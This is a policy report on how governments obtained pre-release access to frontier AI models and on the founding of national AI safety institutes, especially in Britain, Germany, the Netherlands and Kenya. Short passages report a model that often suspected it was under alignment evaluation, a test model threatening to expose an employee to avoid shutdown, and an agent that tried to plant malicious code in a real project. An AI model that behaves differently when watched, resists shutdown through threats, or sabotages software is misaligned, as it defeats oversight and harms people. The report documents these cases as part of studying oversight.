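The exception did not extend to Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations did receive it, according to the Financial Times report summarised in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. Its announcement said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and the company was working with the US government to widen access.

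In the same weeks, UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The British government cited that testing when reporters asked about Anthropic.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover the models launched that week.

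A senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models "because they're American companies". *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the official also called this the policy for every new frontier model. The British testing of GPT-6 Astra seems to conflict with that policy, unless American testers had finished before the British began.

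The order of events is also unclear. Butcher (2026) writes in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the White House acted in September, prompting Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic had already restricted it on September 1. Either officials had asked earlier than the reports suggest, or Anthropic guessed what they wanted.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request after private lobbying by Narayan. Neither the companies nor the administration immediately commented, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the interruption lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It would be 40 days if counted from the launch of Mythos 5.1.

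Firmer evidence that access had returned came in November, when UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra just before its launch. The institute also tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which it published in December 2026, found that this version considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, which makes the result of this test unusually hard to interpret.

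British and American observers disagreed about how much the September episode mattered. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute said it was "just the start of what is to come" and that any British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than two years was "unserious". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called it a "worrying precedent", partly because UK AISI has more capacity overall than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wanted governments to make independent testing mandatory.

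Mandatory testing would help with models that companies sell in Britain, but it would have helped little with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic supplied only to organisations in the United States. McBride may turn out to be right about the trend, but the quick reversal suggests that the White House did not care enough about this restriction to defend it when a friendly government complained.

### Why Britain and not the others

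| Government | AI safety institute in April 2026? | First reported access to any Mythos model | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Yes | Mythos Preview, by 13 April | 6 at most |
| Canada, South Korea, Japan, Australia | Yes | Mythos Preview, announced 2–3 June | 56–57 |
| European Union | AI Office | Mythos 5, by 10 September | 156 at most |
| Singapore | Yes | None | – |

France is missing from the table because it isn't clear that any part of its government had access to the model. Other rows could also be wrong if governments have undisclosed arrangements with Anthropic, which does not publish a full list of partners.

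The Decoder attributes UK AISI's early access to its **technical credibility**. The institute had more than 100 technical staff and had tested at least 16 models, including three frontier models before launch. Nowhere else in Europe had a counterpart at that level. Letting such a team test a dangerous model before release is in the developer's own interest, because the team may find a problem in time to fix it. UK AISI had also tested Anthropic's models before, so it had presumably settled the questions about secure access that held up ENISA all summer. This explanation fits April and July very well. It also accounts for the smaller institutes' lack of early access, as none of them had published anything comparable to the British work on attacks. But it cannot explain September, because UK AISI was as capable on 1 September as it had been in July, and it did not improve in October.

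Intelligence ties with Washington best fit the pattern of access in June. The Financial Times reported that the new access covered NATO, ENISA and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to The Australia Today's *Australian organisations get access to Anthropic’s restricted AI model*. In Canada the model went to a branch of the signals intelligence agency, and in Australia the signals intelligence agency spoke for the government. But Canada and Australia had the same ties in April, when they got no access, and Japan and Korea, which are outside the alliance, gained access at the same time as they did. Britain's ties did not protect it in September either.

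Diplomacy in a broader sense is a better explanation. After the April launch, The Strategist's *After Mythos, Australia should prepare to battle for access to frontier AI* predicted that governments might have to negotiate with one another for frontier models, and that even this might not be enough. Bessent's promise to Japan and Narayan's lobbying both look like examples of such negotiation.

**EU regulation** is a poor explanation for which governments had access, though it was popular in Brussels. The governments of Canada, Japan, Singapore and South Korea are not subject to it, and they had no more access in April than Germany did. Anthropic had also signed the EU's code of practice, so it was not refusing all dealings with the EU. In September, the American lawyer Preston Byrne made a similar argument about Britain, blaming its rules on online speech. But Britain had those rules both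 when it got Mythos Preview and when it regained access.

**The model was not on the EU market**, as Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the AI Act, pointed out. If Anthropic had released it there, the company would have faced binding duties. The Commission therefore had no legal remedy, and the AI Office could not have compelled a developer until August anyway. But no law obliged Anthropic to help Britain either, so the model's absence from the EU market doesn't explain why the company voluntarily gave Britain what it did not give the EU.

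**Company choice** is the best-supported explanation, since developers sometimes treated the same public body differently. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra before it had Mythos 5, and UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra at about the time Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Each body had the same staff, legal powers and alliances whichever company it dealt with. But the comparison can't separate Anthropic's preferences from American pressure. The White House had opposed expanding Glasswing, the US government had already switched off two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic said publicly that it was coordinating with officials. OpenAI had less of that history in September and may have felt freer to grant access.

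The most likely explanation combines several of these. Anthropic and the American government decided whether anyone abroad could get access to a Mythos model. When they allowed it, a strong testing team they already knew got access first and could examine the model most closely. Having an institute made no visible difference for Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Singapore, although their talks with Anthropic may have gone better because someone taking part understood the subject.

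One country is too little evidence for a general rule, however. Britain has the largest institute outside the United States, but it was also the first to found one, has close intelligence ties to Washington, and had years to build relationships with the developers. Any of these could have mattered more than the hundred testers. Finding out would require a second government to build a team of that size without Britain's other advantages, and none has yet.

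## Germany, which had no institute until 2026

Germany is the best-documented case of a country that could easily have afforded an AI safety institute and went without one. It signed the Seoul statement on 21 May 2024 and decided to create an institute on 8 June 2026, just over two years later. In between, it had strong university research in AI and a capable cybersecurity agency, but nobody in government whose main job was to test frontier models.

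### Two years without a decision

The German government seems to have thought that existing bodies already covered AI safety. No ministry, party or industry group is known to have campaigned against an institute, so open opposition doesn't seem to explain the delay.

Germany's federal government set out its position in July 2025, in reply to 30 questions from the opposition party AfD about AI systems that resist human control (Bundesregierung, 2025). It said that EU law already regulated AI models and that it planned no further national rules. It added that the EU's AI Office supervised general-purpose models and reported unforeseen risks to member states. It also described the safety network agreed in Seoul as open to research programmes and regulators as well as safety institutes. The Seoul text allowed this reading, under which Germany could take part without founding a new body.

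Political timing probably contributed to the delay. Germany held an election in February 2025 and got a new government in May. In July that government could not say how much it would spend on AI safety research in 2025 or 2026, because neither budget was finished. The digital ministry and the National Security Council, the two bodies most closely involved in the eventual decision, both date from 2025.

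The weakness in the government's position was its reliance on the EU, whose AI Office has no mandate for national security. Pralle and colleagues add that the AI Act defines systemic risk by its effect on the EU market as a whole. A danger that mainly affected German water companies, for example, might not meet that definition.

### Who pressed for an institute

Scientists and a small think tank were the first to press for a German institute. In early 2025 German AI researchers called for one in an open letter. On 17 March, Fox and Leicht (2025) complained in *Warum Deutschland ein AI Security Institute braucht* that nothing had happened since the Seoul summit. Both worked for Kira, a think tank that studies the risks and effects of AI. They proposed an institute that would spot new trends early, advise the government on AI and national security, and do technical research on threats, for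 about €60 million a year. Nine days later Kira entered the proposal in parliament's lobbying register (Kira, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

Fox and Leicht thought it risky to assume that the American and British institutes would share urgent findings in time, especially findings that mainly concerned the US or UK. They also argued that foreign institutes would want a contact in the German government who could assess the information and act on it. Under Cohen and Levinthal's theory, a country without experts may understand less of the information it receives. If Fox and Leicht are right, it may also receive less.

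They also worried that Germany would be excluded from alliances. The Hoover Institution, an American think tank, had published a proposal for a Five Eyes coalition on AI, which would have left Germany out. So far this fear has been only partly justified. Germany had to wait for Mythos, but it was on the June list of new Project Glasswing countries.

A group of researchers proposed a broader design in October 2025, according to Pralle and colleagues. It was probably the plan described in *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*, from CERTAIN, a research centre for trusted AI. Seven people from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), the CISPA cybersecurity centre, and the universities of Oxford and Freiburg wrote the plan. One of them, Kevin Baum, warned against adding another centre to a fragmented field. He wanted a "roof" to connect AI companies, German industry,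 scientists, standards bodies and the authorities.

Industry groups became more visible in 2026. Bitkom, an association of more than 2,300 digital companies, set out its own design for an institute in June. The KI Bundesverband, which represents German AI companies, registered its demand for an institute on 29 June, three weeks after the government decided to create one. Its entry, *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), also calls for German and European AI systems to detect and fend off cyberattacks. OpenAI followed on 5 August with *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026), which offers the company's experience from abroad. Register entries can lag behind lobbying, but by then companies had more to gain from influencing the institute's design than from arguing that Germany needed one.

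### Where the expertise was

Germany had most of the ingredients of frontier-risk expertise, but different organisations held them.

The BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, knew the most about attacks on German networks. Its work on AI covered general methods and specific systems, such as those that recognise traffic signs. The BSI, the TÜV association of technical inspectors and a Fraunhofer research institute also ran yearly workshops on how to audit AI systems. This knowledge is more useful for certifying a car's vision system than for finding out whether a general-purpose model can take over a company network.

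DFKI had AI researchers and a link to the international discussion. Its chief executive, Antonio Krüger, represents Germany on the International AI Safety Report, according to DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026). Like Liming Zhu in Australia, Krüger was also running another organisation.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has an Institute for AI Safety and Security in Sankt Augustin and Ulm, but its field is different from frontier testing. DLR's *The Institute for AI Safety and Security* describes work on standard-compliant AI, secure data networks and autonomous vehicles.

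| Body | What it could contribute | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| BSI | Cybersecurity staff, knowledge of threats, a direct route to the interior ministry | Early access to models, a known team for testing them |
| DFKI, CISPA and universities | AI researchers, computing | Early access to models, a duty to warn ministers |
| Kira | People who followed frontier AI and understood policy | Testers, computing, an official role |
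| German Aerospace Center's institute | Engineers who make AI safe in vehicles and data networks | A remit for frontier models |

None of them is known to have had pre-deployment access to models, or a permanent team that could build and run a test like UK AISI's. BSI may have done unpublished work. Lack of software was not the obstacle, because anyone could download Inspect.

Money was not the main obstacle either. The federal government spent about €9.4 million in 2023 and €7.9 million in 2024 on interdisciplinary projects for safe and ethical AI. It also gave €50 million a year to five university AI centres that did some related research. This was about two-thirds of UK AISI's budget, which Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)* (2026) puts at more than €76 million. But the centres' professors spent the money on the whole range of AI research, and no minister could redirect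 them to work on a new model the week it came out.

In July 2025, the government replied to a question from the AfD about tests in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, threatened to reveal a fictional employee's private information to avoid being shut down. The model did so in 84% of the runs. The government said it had no further information about the tests. Anthropic had published an account of them two months earlier, so an official who followed frontier models could have explained in a paragraph what the company had tested and how artificial the scenario was.

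The government named the International AI Safety Report as one of its sources on what models can do. That report is a good summary of the science, but an annual review can't help much with a model that is two months old.

It would be unfair to conclude too much from one answer. Governments often reply briefly to hostile questions, and the digital ministry, which sent this reply, was less than three months old. Still, we should expect this kind of answer from a government with experts at its agencies and research centres but nobody assigned to the subject.

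### Mythos and the June decision

The idea of a German institute gained wider attention after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, as the public debated whether attackers could use the model against the country's financial system (Wählisch, 2026, *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*). BSI had still not been able to test the model.

The National Security Council, which the chancellor chairs, made its decision 62 days after the Mythos announcement. No German government had done so in the 686 days between Seoul and that announcement. The timing strongly suggests that Mythos sped up the decision, but it can't have been the only cause. Scientists and Kira had been asking for an institute for more than a year, and researchers had a detailed proposal by October 2025. Germany might have founded an institute later even without Mythos.

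Mythos may have influenced the institute's purpose as well as its timing. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the council's goal was to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany. The October proposal was broader, and ministers seem to have narrowed it to fit the danger that was in the news.

Bitkom (2026) welcomed the decision, and its board member Susanne Dehmel said it put Germany level with countries such as Britain, the United States and France. Her claim was premature because Germany had decided to start but had not yet done so.

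### A virtual institute in Berlin

The German AI Safety and Security Institute (DE-AISI) began as a virtual body. It is a "nucleus" that uses the existing capacity of two agencies. BSI covers security, and the Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, covers safety. The digital and interior ministries set up the institute together, according to Invest in Berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute* (2026).

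This let Germany start quickly. By early August the digital ministry reported that the nucleus was working and had begun exchanges with the French and British institutes and the AI Office. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, without a ceremony or photo call, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026).

The institute is meant to give the government scientific and technical advice on advanced models. It has no regulatory role and will not enforce the AI Act. In a second phase, the digital ministry plans to expand the institute's capacity and the range of subjects it covers. The institute is also supposed to assess the opportunities of AI and share security findings with companies and civil society. Joint statements with Britain and France suggest that Germany wants it to join the international network.

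As of 27 October, the government still had no concrete plans for the institute's long-term organisation, staffing or funding and intended to build it up step by step, according to the Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). The number of people now working in the nucleus doesn't seem to be public. Germany therefore has a working office but not yet an institute with its own legal form and long-term budget, so it still belongs in a separate category from the nine countries that have one.

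The site is only half decided. The first phase is in Berlin, close to the ministries that the institute will advise, and it will be easier to discuss classified material there in person. But Germany traditionally spreads its federal institutions around the country, and several places had competed for this one:

- **Saarbrücken** has DFKI, CISPA and branch offices of both agencies in the nucleus. The state government offered to help with money, possibly by paying the rent for a time.
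- **Munich** had the support of the Bavarian government, which pointed to the city's technology companies and researchers.
- **Darmstadt** and **Dresden** had backers in the federal parliament.
- **Bonn** is where BSI has its headquarters.

Saarland still hopes to win the second phase. Pralle and colleagues favour keeping the institute in Berlin, partly because it may be easier to recruit people there. They compare this to the foreign intelligence service's move from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin, which the government justified by the need for quick communication. Splitting the institute between two cities would please more politicians, but what is probably a small team would then have to coordinate across two sites as well as two agencies and two ministries.

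### The dispute over the remit

Bitkom wants the institute to study only what frontier models mean for Germany's security and sovereignty, and to leave employment, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to other authorities. According to Wählisch, DFKI researchers want the remit to include privacy, ethics and human oversight, as well as the use of AI in workplaces, hospitals, public services and policing.

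The researchers argue that AI will affect far more Germans through a hiring decision or a medical diagnosis than through a biological weapon. A broad institute could also use people who already work on these subjects in Germany. The main argument against it is staffing. Someone who can tell whether a hospital's software treats patients fairly usually can't design a difficult cyber test, so the institute would need two sets of specialists, and the second would be hard to hire even on its own. Germany also already has regulators for data protection and product safety, but it had no known team for testing frontier models. For frontier risk at least, Bitkom has the better argument.

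An institute that stayed out of consumer and data protection would also cause less trouble for Bitkom's members, which include German companies and most of the large international ones. But their interest doesn't make the argument about scarce staff wrong.

An institute with a narrow remit could still cover more than cybersecurity. Bitkom's own list includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation alongside cyberattacks. Pralle and colleagues would also include specialised models, such as those trained on genetic sequences, if those models could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They report that other proposals also include biological and loss-of-control risks, so supporters of an institute broadly agree that it should cover more than cyberattacks. It is unclear whether the government agrees, because its June decision seems to have been mainly about cybersecurity.

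The nucleus has the same bias. It consists of a cybersecurity agency and a network regulator, which probably employ few biologists. Unless the institute hires or borrows some, it will probably depend on foreign results for biological risk, even if its remit covers the subject.

### Keeping the institute apart from regulators

Almost everyone in the German debate wants an institute without regulatory powers, because developers might then trust it with unreleased models. The current structure makes that trust harder to earn, because BNetzA has a central role in enforcing the AI Act in Germany and BSI has enforcement powers over information security.

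Pralle and colleagues describe how this could go wrong. A developer voluntarily shows the institute that its model has a dangerous weakness. BNetzA learns of it through the nucleus and asks the European Commission to use its powers against the company, which gives the next developer a good reason to share nothing. To prevent this, they suggest that the institute might give BSI and BNetzA only general findings about frontier risk, without confidential information about particular companies.

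That would protect developers' trust, but it could also make it harder for the institute to get its findings acted on. If the institute found that a model due for release the following week could break into a common type of hospital system, a general warning that AI models are getting better at hacking would give BSI little to work with. BSI would need to know which flaw the model exploits and how soon the public can use the model. Withholding such details would recreate the gap that slowed Australia's response to the Medicare intrusion.

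Wählisch wants the government to decide in advance which authority can demand a fix, when the institute must involve BSI, BNetzA or the AI Office, and when it should tell the public. Germany could combine the two positions by listing a few emergencies in which the institute must pass on specific findings, and showing developers the list before they hand over a model. Some companies might refuse those terms, but an institute barred from telling the national cybersecurity agency about an imminent attack would not be much use to Germany.

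The institute also has to run its own tests safely. Wählisch argues for strict limits on internet access and constant monitoring, citing UK AISI's July incident, in which an agent tried to put malicious code into a real software project. This work, too, needs specialists that Germany has yet to hire.

### Pay law and the case for a state-owned company

DPA's *Germany to set up national AI safety institute* (2026) reported that digital minister Karsten Wildberger wants a body modelled on the British institute, with "world-class experts". German pay law makes hiring them difficult. A federal authority has to follow the public-sector pay scales. An organisation outside the civil service is not bound by them in the same way, but if it depends on federal funding, the *Besserstellungsverbot* bars it from paying its staff more than comparable federal employees.

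Suppose, with invented numbers, that a comparable federal specialist earns €90,000 and the institute wants to offer a tester €180,000. The pay scale would prevent an authority from offering that. A state-owned company could write the contract, but unless it had an exemption to pay the full amount, the *Besserstellungsverbot* would still hold the salary to about €90,000. Market pay is also rising further above public-sector pay. Pralle and colleagues cite figures from Rise, a payroll company, showing that pay for AI safety specialists has risen by 45% since 2023.

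Fox and Leicht, Bitkom, and Pralle and colleagues all suggest the same solution, a limited company (GmbH) owned by the federal government and modelled on SPRIND, the federal agency for disruptive innovation. A 2023 law lets SPRIND pay staff above the usual limit when there are compelling reasons, without waiting for a ministry's approval while a candidate considers another offer.

The same law makes SPRIND's budget more flexible. Federal money normally has to be spent within the year, which is a poor fit for a field whose priorities change within months. SPRIND can carry 30% of its annual federal funding into later years and move it between approved purposes. If DE-AISI had the same right and the €75 million a year that Bitkom proposes, it could do this with €22.5 million of it.

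None of this comes automatically with the legal form. Bitkom thinks the cabinet could create the company quickly on its own, but parliament would have to pass a law to grant the pay exemption and, later, access to classified material. Pralle and colleagues leave open whether a public authority could get similar freedoms.

A company would also be open to political influence, because the government, as its only shareholder, would appoint the director and could give instructions. This would keep the institute accountable to elected ministers, but a minister could also discourage an embarrassing publication. Wählisch recommends that the institute be free to publish inconvenient findings. If Germany wants that, it will have to write this freedom into the company's founding documents or the law.

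Bitkom's proposed budget is large compared with that of every institute except the British one. Bitkom wants at least €100 million for the first two years and at least €75 million a year after that, which is more than twice the combined annual budgets of the South Korean, Singaporean, Canadian, Australian and Indian institutes. It sensibly proposes releasing the money in stages, and only as the institute attracts top staff, so that the money isn't spent on many ordinary hires.

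Bitkom's first step would be to recruit a technical head with an international reputation, who would then choose the founding team. Candidates of that calibre would want to know what the institute can pay, how long its funding will last and whether it will stay in Berlin. In late October the government could not yet say how long the funding would last.

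## Countries that still have no institute

Most governments still have no institute. Like Germany's before June 2026, they learn about frontier risk from cybersecurity agencies, regulators, international reports and AI companies. The seven countries in the table range from rich to very poor. None of their governments is known to employ people who could run a dangerous-capability test like The Last Ones, although an intelligence service could have such a team without announcing it.

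| Country | Income group | Where ministers can get advice on frontier risk | Plans for an institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | High | National cyber centre, intelligence services | Under study, with the prime minister's support |
| Ireland | High | National cyber centre | None known |
| Italy | High | National cybersecurity agency | Signed the Seoul statement, no decision since |
| Spain | High | AESIA, a market regulator for AI | None known |
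| South Africa | Upper middle | Central bank and treasury, through an international finance body | None known |
| Kenya | Lower middle | The president's technology envoy, national cyber response team | None announced, though Kenya belongs to the international network |
| Rwanda | Low | Technology ministry | None known |

### The Dutch debate

The Netherlands is the closest of the seven to founding an institute. The idea began in September 2025, when members of parliament Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) wrote in *Motie van de leden Kathmann en Six Dijkstra* that the government had a "blind spot" on AI. They wanted a council of independent experts to warn ministers about new risks without being asked. Parliament adopted their motion.

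The Dutch government first considered giving the job to a council planned for its digitalisation strategy, but decided not to set that council up formally. By 1 June 2026 officials were studying the idea of an independent institute modelled on Britain's, according to *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het bericht AI-model Mythos geprezen en gevreesd* (Van Weel and Aerdts, 2026), a reply to parliament from the justice minister and the junior minister for the digital economy. The study was due to run until September.

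Eleven days after that reply, the American export order cut off access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. In questions published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2026), two members of D66, the prime minister's own party, then asked how the government felt about having no independent way to test the models that the Dutch economy depends on. They pointed to Britain's access agreements with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and asked whether the government would found a Dutch institute with the same task as Britain's and suitable powers.

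In September, Dutch prime minister Rob Jetten said he wanted the Netherlands to have an AI safety institute, as other European countries do (Nieuws.nl, *Jetten wil ook AI-veiligheidsinstituut in Nederland*, 2026). He also wanted European countries to move faster on international AI rules, and the Netherlands planned talks on stricter safeguards at the United Nations the following week (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten wants EU AI talks at UN*, 2026).

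But the Dutch government's November AI strategy left the question open. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China*, describes a 28-page letter to parliament in which the government acknowledges that AI will "largely determine our future". According to IO+'s *Dutch government charts its own AI course with €120 million* (2026), the government was still looking into whether to found an institute more than 13 months after the motion. The €120 million, which is for a European AI project from 2027, would pay for about a year and a half of UK AISI, so the Netherlands could afford a serious institute.

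No minister seems to have argued against the idea. The cabinet's only stated reason for caution is that several Dutch bodies already advise the government on AI. Germany's government thought much the same until Mythos. IO+ gives cyberattacks and disinformation as examples of the risks the institute might cover, which is a little odd for one modelled on Britain's. If it covered only those, the Netherlands would still have nobody testing AI models for biological weapons or loss-of-control risks.

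The Netherlands already has some expertise. On 9 December 2024, 16 months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the two Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator completed an analysis of how AI strengthens existing threats, according to Berendsen, Sjoerdsma and Aerdts (2026). Parliament had asked for it that May. A government can therefore study how attackers might use AI without founding an institute, and its intelligence services are probably the right people to do it. They know what attackers want and where Dutch defences are weak, but measuring what a new model can do is a separate skill.

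### Mythos in The Hague and Dublin

In April 2026, two members of the Dutch parliament asked whether governments should get Mythos so that they could find and fix flaws in their systems. The cabinet took 38 days to answer. It missed a parliamentary round table on cybersecurity in the meantime because it had not received all the information it needed.

Van Weel and Aerdts advised restraint and gave three reasons:

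- Independent research had found that detecting flaws often doesn't require a frontier model, and the gap between frontier and lesser models might be smaller than the news coverage suggested.
- The supplier sets the terms of access, so using the model could make the Netherlands more dependent on a company outside Europe.
- The government could organise AI-assisted searches for flaws safely if it did not tie them to one supplier.

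The second and third are policy judgements that need no laboratory. The first is a technical claim, and a tester would have asked whether the smaller models searched a whole program or were shown the part that contained the flaw. Finding a flaw in a short section of code that someone has already picked out is much easier than finding it in a million lines. A fair comparison would give both models the same full program, tell neither where to look, and count the real flaws, the false alarms and the cost.

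The research also covered only part of the danger, the ability to spot flaws. Mythos Preview had also taken over a whole simulated network in UK AISI's April test. A less capable model could be nearly as good at spotting flaws and still fail badly at taking over a network.

The Dutch cabinet may still have been broadly right. Singapore's government had also played down the idea of a sudden leap, and open-weight models turned out to be only months behind on hacking. But the ministers did not name the research they relied on, and nobody in their government is known to have checked it. A government can easily receive findings, but to question them it needs someone who has run similar tests and knows how they go wrong.

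The national cyber centre sounded more worried than the cabinet. Another reply from the Dutch government cites a statement by the centre whose title translates as "Anthropic's frontier model Mythos calls for immediate action". The two positions are compatible, since organisations should install security updates faster whether or not the government uses Mythos. The statement suggests that the agency closest to the problem reached a practical conclusion from published material, and that governments without a testing team could do the same.

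By the end of August, the cabinet had softened its position slightly. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*, Aerdts (2026) repeated the point about independent research but conceded that companies without frontier models could, over time, become less able to find and fix flaws. The American government had not warned the cabinet about the June cut-off. For Europe's share of the world's AI computing power, the cabinet relied on figures that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025, and it had no newer source to confirm them.

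Aerdts also declined to discuss publicly the government's analyses of its dependence on foreign AI but offered to brief parliament in confidence, so the Dutch government may know more than its letters show.

In a more modest response, Ireland's national cybersecurity agency, also called the NCSC, read Anthropic's technical material and published a statement that the model's abilities "appear to represent a significant change" in how people find and patch flaws. The agency had been following the subject since 2023. It also told readers that the model was "currently unavailable for independent testing", so they could judge how far to rely on the assessment. A small agency can do this well, and it is much better than repeating the developer's account without comment.

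### Regulators in Spain and Italy

Spain founded a national AI regulator, AESIA, in 2023. Italy passed a law in September 2025 that divides AI supervision between its digital and cybersecurity agencies. Such bodies can look like substitutes for an institute, and their power to give orders makes them stronger in one respect.

Their powers mostly concern AI products, though. National regulators can take a non-compliant high-risk system off the market, but, as Van Weel and Aerdts explain, only the European Commission supervises general-purpose models. AESIA could examine software that a hospital uses to rank patients, but it would have no right to demand a new American model from its developer if a Spanish minister wanted to know whether the model can hack into power companies.

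An EU member state without an institute could ask the EU's AI Office about frontier risk. Regulators, the Commission and national experts also exchange knowledge on the European AI Board, and national cyber response teams have a similar network supported by ENISA. These meetings help countries with few specialists of their own. But the AI Office may not be free to share everything a developer tells it, and its small safety unit would have to answer questions from 27 governments.

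Neither Spain nor Italy is known to have estimated the cost of an institute or refused to found one. In June, both were on the list of countries with new Project Glasswing members, but so was the Netherlands, whose cabinet had advised restraint the day before. The new members included companies, so the list probably reflects what banks and telecoms firms wanted more than what ministers knew.

### Kenya's seat in the network

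Kenya has done more than any other African country to join government discussions of frontier AI. In March 2024 President William Ruto appointed Philip Thigo as special envoy on technology, with an office that belongs to both the presidency and the foreign ministry. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* calls this the first post of its kind in Africa. Thigo had already joined the UN secretary-general's 39-member advisory body on AI, and he represented Kenya when the international network of AI safety institutes launched in San Francisco, according to the Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*.

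Lusige (2026) reported in *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* that the envoy, Thigo, also met Anthropic's leaders in Silicon Valley in July 2026. Two months later, Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration on responsible AI, research and applications. Whitehead (2026) noted in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* that they signed it days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats.

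A Kenyan president can therefore get a briefing on frontier risk from someone who knows the people involved, which many richer countries could not promise. But diplomacy has shifted the work towards other subjects. The July meetings were meant to improve public services and help Kenyan innovation. Kenya was also working with Australia, Britain and others in September on an AI safety declaration focused particularly on protecting children, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). That work is worthwhile, but it won't help officials in Nairobi judge a cyber evaluation.

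Much of this activity also depends on one person, an envoy who travels between summits. Cohen and Levinthal's worry about gatekeepers applies more strongly here than it did in Australia, because officials at home must be able to use what the envoy learns.

Kenya's national cyber response team, the National KE-CIRT/CC, combines staff from the Communications Authority and law enforcement. Its *Cybersecurity Report* (2026) covers April to June 2026, the quarter in which Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and widened access to it. The team made the correct and important point that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its use by attackers. It advised organisations to adopt AI-based detection, check every user's identity continuously and share intelligence about threats. The report's section on emerging threats does not name any AI model or estimate what one can do.

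The National KE-CIRT/CC also counted more than 20.7 million advisories in the quarter, or about 228,000 a day. Software must produce nearly all of these, so the total reflects how much routine defence the team handles and is weak evidence of whether anyone had time to study Mythos.

The network's joint tests have given Kenya practice at only part of an evaluation. To do the rest, Kenya would still need computers, software engineers and a reason for the government to pay them.

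### South Africa and Rwanda

South Africa got its news about Mythos through its financial officials. Its central bank governor and the head of its treasury sit on the Financial Stability Board, a group of finance ministries and central banks that monitors risks to the world's financial system. In May 2026 Anthropic planned to brief the board on weaknesses that Mythos had found. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had asked for the briefing, according to TechCentral's *Anthropic to brief financial regulators on Mythos AI risk* (2026).

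All the G20 countries belong to this board, so Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and Turkey could expect the same information without an institute. Kenya and Rwanda are not members. These briefings are useful because central banks can order the banks they supervise to act. However, the developer chooses what to present, and because the people listening are responsible for banks, the briefings do not directly warn whoever runs the hospitals or the electricity grid.

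Modern Diplomacy's *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (2026) treated Anthropic's selection of partners as a problem for poorer countries in general. Poorer countries run much of the same software as the rich countries whose companies got the model first, but usually have fewer people to install the fixes.

Rwanda's closest documented tie to a frontier developer is a three-year agreement with Anthropic. According to the technology ministry's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, the agreement covers education, health and government services and builds on a 2025 education partnership. Anthropic is to provide technical support and training for officials using AI.

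Rwanda has no known public plan to found an institute. For a low-income country, it is sensible to put useful AI tools first. A health ministry short of doctors has more to gain next year from a tool that helps nurses than from a red team. But officials who learn about AI through such tools will find out how to get good answers from Claude, and perhaps where it fails in Kinyarwanda, while their main source on its dangers will be the company that makes it.

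### Reports and training from abroad

The most widely available substitute for an institute is the International AI Safety Report, which is free to read. Scientists from many countries contribute to it, so a government can trust it more than a company's announcement. *Kenya moves towards AI policy* (Kimaiyo, 2026) reports that policymakers and academics heard the safety report's main findings at Daystar University in Kenya in September 2026.

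The report's purpose is to give policymakers a shared understanding of the evidence "without making specific policy recommendations", in Kimaiyo's words. Someone in each country must therefore work out what a finding about AI-assisted hacking, for example, means for the local tax authority.

The United Nations now also has an Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence. Kenya has been closely involved in the UN's work on AI, according to The Standard's *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*. The panel gives countries outside the international network some say in a scientific body. Like the International AI Safety Report, it assesses existing research, so it will tell governments where experts agree but will not test new models for them.

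Training could help more in the long run if it covers the right skills. JKUAT, a Kenyan public university, announced that its AI centre had become a founding member of a UN-supported network for building AI skills, which launched in Geneva in July 2026. That spring, the Communications Authority of Kenya ran a cybersecurity competition for students with the Chinese company Huawei. More than 3,000 people took part, and the winners received mentoring and visits to organisations that run critical infrastructure.

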